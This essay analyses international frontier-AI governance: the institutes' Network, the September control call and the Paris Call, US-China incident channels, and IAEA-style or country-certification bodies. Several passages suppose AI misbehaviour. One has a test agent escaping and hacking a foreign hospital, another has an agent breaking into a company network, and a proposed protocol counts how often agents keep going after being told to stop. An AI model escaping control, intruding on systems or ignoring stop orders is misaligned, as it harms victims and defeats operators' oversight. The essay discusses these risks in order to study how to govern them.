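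Neither Canada nor the UK has many frontier developers. Canada's best-known developer is Cohere, and Prime Minister Mark Carney has announced that the federal government will invest $1.6 billion in it, according to Global News. A joint test of a Cohere model might be easy to arrange, but Canada would have a financial stake in the result, so the UK would have good reason to repeat Canada's share of the testing.

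The number of bilateral partnerships needed also grows quickly with membership. The Network's ten members would need 45 to connect every pair, and each could have different rules on secrecy and access.

### What the Network may do

The Network's ten members adopted a mission statement in November 2024. In it, they planned to work together on research, common testing practices, shared approaches to interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They qualified most of these plans with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and no member promised to accept another's results or act on them.

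The members handle disagreements about method by leaving them unresolved. When they published their areas of consensus in February 2026, they also listed the open questions, so no member had to be outvoted. This works for questions that can wait a year, such as how flexible a report template should be, but it would not work for deciding whether a developer may release a model next week.

The Network's shift in focus from safety to measurement in December 2025 probably helped keep the US involved. NIST says the Network focuses on strengthening the science behind evaluation, and lists countering "authoritarian influence" among the US centre's aims in the Network. Measurement is also useful to every member, whatever its risk threshold. The members finished their first best practice document seven months after the change.

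The main loss is the plan to interpret results together. The July document omits interpretation, and the Network has no other public process for comparing how its members would respond to a dangerous result. The name change may not be the cause, since the US was already missing from the agent exercise in mid-2025, months earlier.

If the members had insisted on keeping safety in the mandate and the US had left, the Network would have lost the country where most leading AI developers are based. Keeping the US in a Network with a narrower mandate therefore seems better for measurement. But members who want to compare risk thresholds now have to do it elsewhere, and China is unlikely to join a group that one member uses to counter authoritarian influence.

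### The September call

Two groups of leaders have tried to go beyond measurement. On 21 September 2026, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a one-page appeal at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) makes three requests. Companies should accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region can get "trusted evaluation". UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

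The Finnish list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The next day, the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The call was open to new signatories, so another country had probably joined overnight. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed.

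Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he signed because the risks cross borders and safeguards therefore need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Like most signatories, Singapore depends on models from countries that did not sign.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the second group on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the same document as the Paris Declaration that the Dutch government published. Its signatories plan a common framework that will focus on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and recognise that the Network can help make results more comparable.

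Both companies and governments signed this text, which requires less of companies than the September call does. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A developer that currently gives foreign institutes no access could therefore keep refusing it and still claim to comply. The promise of "strict compliance" with national safety standards also adds little in countries that have set no such standards for frontier models.

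The signatories' most concrete promise is a public repository of non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The Government of the Netherlands says it could include test protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. A standard format would make it obvious when two institutes had used different token budgets or model versions. The signatories haven't said who will run the repository or when it will open.

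Withholding sensitive results could also mislead readers, because alarming findings are more likely to be sensitive. Suppose institutes run 20 tests and 5 of them find a dangerous ability. If the institutes withhold 4 of those 5 and publish everything else, readers will see one dangerous result in 16, or about 6%, when the true share is 25%. The institutes could prevent this by listing every test they run and noting which results they withheld.

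#### Who signed

Published lists of the Paris signatories differ. The Dutch government names nine countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, from the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, both leave out Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK.

The most likely explanation is that someone confused attending the meeting with signing the declaration. Leaders of eight countries joined Macron at the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), and those eight countries plus France are the nine on the Dutch list. That list is an official document from a signatory, which would normally outweigh press reports, and Global News also counts Japan among the endorsers. But Libnanews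 reported that Stubb confirmed Finland's support for the declaration, and that Downing Street confirmed only that Andy Burnham took part. Six governments certainly signed, and the other three may only have attended.

The Dutch list has nine companies, and Stanciuc adds a tenth, Japan's Sakana AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the US did not sign. No official EU representative attended, according to Al Bayan, although EU law already binds developers that sell in France, Finland and the Netherlands.

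The Network's members are divided over the two declarations. Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore backed the September call, while France, Canada and possibly Japan and the UK signed the Paris declaration. The US and South Korea are on neither list. If the Paris signatories want the Network to help with their common framework, they will need the consent of members that never agreed to build one.

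### Declarations without enforcement

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text, but that it would fail without regulators to follow up, because voluntary promises by AI companies have failed before.

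The outcome of the 2024 Seoul promises partly supports him, because many companies published policies but governments never produced shared thresholds. Publishing a document costs a company much less than delaying a profitable model can. Given that record, the Paris signatories are more likely to add documents to a repository than to hold back a release.

In defence of the declarations, a binding text would have taken much longer to negotiate, and OpenAI and Anthropic might not have signed it. A voluntary text can also gain legal force later. Canada could require developers to report incidents in the format the signatories agree on. The European Commission can already demand documents about a model and could ask for them in that format. The criticism would then apply only to countries that did nothing further.

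cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports a different objection to the September call. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, said that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, during which companies could carry on as before. He wants the EU and the US to enforce existing laws against hacking, hold developers liable and threaten their executives with prison.

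Governments can do this while they negotiate, so Spielkamp's proposal is a reason to start before a treaty is agreed, without giving up on one. Enforcement would also work better for some harms than others. Prosecutors can investigate an agent that has broken into a company's network, but they can't do much about a model that is merely capable of helping with a biological weapon, and prosecution after an attack would come too late to prevent the harm.

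### Testing between rivals

China belongs to none of these arrangements, although its developers publish some of the most capable open models. But senior Chinese and US officials met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping later that week, the US announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

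The two governments have therefore agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they don't appear to have agreed on joint tests, shared thresholds or access to each other's models.

An incident channel is still worth having. Suppose an agent in an American test escapes and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese officials would see an attack from an American address and might suspect the US government. With a channel in place, US officials could call within hours to explain what had happened and help the hospital shut the agent out. A government that had attacked on purpose could make the same call, so the explanation would be more credible if the US also sent the agent's logs.

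Joint tests would be hardest for hacking. Both governments use hacking abilities against foreign targets, so neither would want to show the other how to get a model's best performance. Joint tests for loss of control are more promising, because a model that ignores its operators is a danger to whichever country runs it. Each side could choose a model from its own country with published weights, which would give both sides access. Both could then run the same protocol on the two models, such as telling an agent to stop halfway through a task and counting how often it carries on.

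If the scores matched, both governments would know that they can measure this behaviour in the same way. They would learn nothing about unreleased models, which worry them most, but either side could use the shared method to describe a future problem so that the other could check for it in its own models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a similarly gradual approach at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He would start with narrow agreements that every member can support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons (ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026)). He also proposed common global norms for testing models for loss of control. Rivals have reached a narrow agreement before, in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

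### A body that convenes states

At the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already asked for an "international forum". It would set globally accepted testing standards, provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give countries a place to cooperate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). The September call adds verification and the power to convene states. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call doesn't create the body or specify the thresholds that would trigger a meeting.

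States would have to agree on a capability threshold, which should be easier if crossing it triggers a meeting rather than a ban. Country A, which accepts a 1% risk, and Country B, which accepts only 0.1%, will not agree on a threshold for withholding a model. But both could agree to meet about any model that can break into a hardened network without help, since they would lose only a day if the model turned out to be well protected.

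States also have to find out in time to respond. OpenAI released Astra only two days after announcing that it was Critical, so ministers meeting in response would barely have had time to read the results. The body would need to hear from the developer or an institute before release, and it would need a threshold well below the ability that members fear.

Someone then has to confirm that the model has crossed the threshold. If only the home country has access to the model, it effectively decides whether the other countries ever meet. Suppose instead that five institutes test the model and their errors are independent. Each has an 80% chance of detecting a real crossing and a 10% chance of reporting a false one.

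| Rule for calling a meeting | Chance of a meeting if the model has crossed | Chance if it has not |
|---|---|---|
| One of five institutes reports a crossing | over 99.9% | 41% |
| Two of five report it | 99% | 8% |
| Both institutes report it, if only two have access | 64% | 1% |

Requiring reports from two of five institutes would prevent most unnecessary meetings and miss almost no real crossings. With only two institutes, requiring both to report would miss more than a third of real crossings, so poor access could outweigh the benefit of better rules. These figures would be too optimistic if the institutes all used the same test, because they would then make the same mistakes.

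Finally, the meeting has to lead to action. Even a body with no power over developers could help states carry out graded responses they had agreed on beforehand, such as warning hospitals or restricting the model to vetted users. Without such a plan, ministers would have to negotiate under time pressure, and the home country could wait until the developer released the model.

#### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

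Støre compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA uses a physical threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb. Its inspectors weigh material, seal containers and install cameras to check that none goes missing.

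Training a large model also leaves physical traces. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and is in use 40% of the time completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. To reach 10²⁶ operations in that time, a developer needs about 32,000 such chips, which would draw tens of megawatts. Inspectors could find a data centre of that size and count its chips.

The comparison with nuclear material no longer holds after training. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Anyone who gets hold of the weights can copy them without removing the original, which is impossible with plutonium. Inspectors would also have to run tests to learn what the model can do, and those tests are much less reliable than weighing nuclear material.

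An AI inspection agency would also need to focus on different countries from nuclear inspectors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons have to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the US and China, open only the sites they choose. If an AI agency copied these rules, it would inspect countries such as Kenya and Norway thoroughly but would need invitations to inspect sites in the US and China, where companies build most frontier models.

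Enforcement has the same gap. The IAEA's board can report a violation to the Security Council, where the US and China each have a veto. Inspection has sometimes failed even against weaker countries. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s, and North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month.

The IAEA is still a useful precedent in one respect. The US and the Soviet Union both supported it during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The US and China may similarly both want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists. But the agency opened in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, which supports Spielkamp's point about time.

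#### Certifying countries instead of models

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) made a more detailed proposal in *International Governance of Civilian AI*: an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies or models. To be certified, a country would have to regulate its developers according to international minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. The proposal borrows from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee their airlines.

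Checking whether a country enforces its rules is easier than judging whether a model is safe. An inspector can read the law, interview officials and compare a few reports with the test logs, much as visiting OECD inspectors do for chemicals. The inspector's organisation also wouldn't need access to every unreleased model.

A country with lax thresholds could still pass such an audit. A minimum standard written like California's law would require developers to follow a procedure but would not limit how much risk they accept. To prevent this, members would have to agree on a common limit on risk, which they have so far failed to do. Trager and his co-authors also limit the plan to civilian AI, so it would not cover a military model.

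The trade ban also has to be credible. It could work against a small country that tried to attract developers with weak rules, since it would lose more in exports than it gained in investment. It would hardly work against the US, because if the US stayed out, members would have to ban goods made with American AI, which their own companies use to write software, design products and answer customers. The organisation could therefore protect an agreement among the major powers but could not force them into one.

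### The UN and the G20

The UN has started by gathering evidence. Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September call and urged member states to explore the proposed institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). On the same day, he welcomed a brief on loss of human control from the UN's scientific panel on AI and encouraged experts from national institutes and frontier developers to engage with the panel. The panel could give governments without an institute an independent summary of test results, though the summary's quality would depend on what institutes and developers agree to share.

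The UK would rather work through the G20, a group of major economies it will chair in 2027. Burnham did not sign the September call, and Stanciuc reported that he said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the British presidency. The G20 includes all six AI powers missing from the September call, so it avoids the main weakness of the declarations. But it leaves out Singapore and represents Kenya only through the African Union.

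The G20 decides by consensus, so the US, China and every other member has a veto. This makes it very unlikely that members will adopt a shared risk threshold or a duty to let foreign institutes test unreleased models. They might agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and how quickly to report one. Both declarations call for shared incident reporting, the US and China already have a channel for it, and no government would have to reveal its risk threshold to take part.
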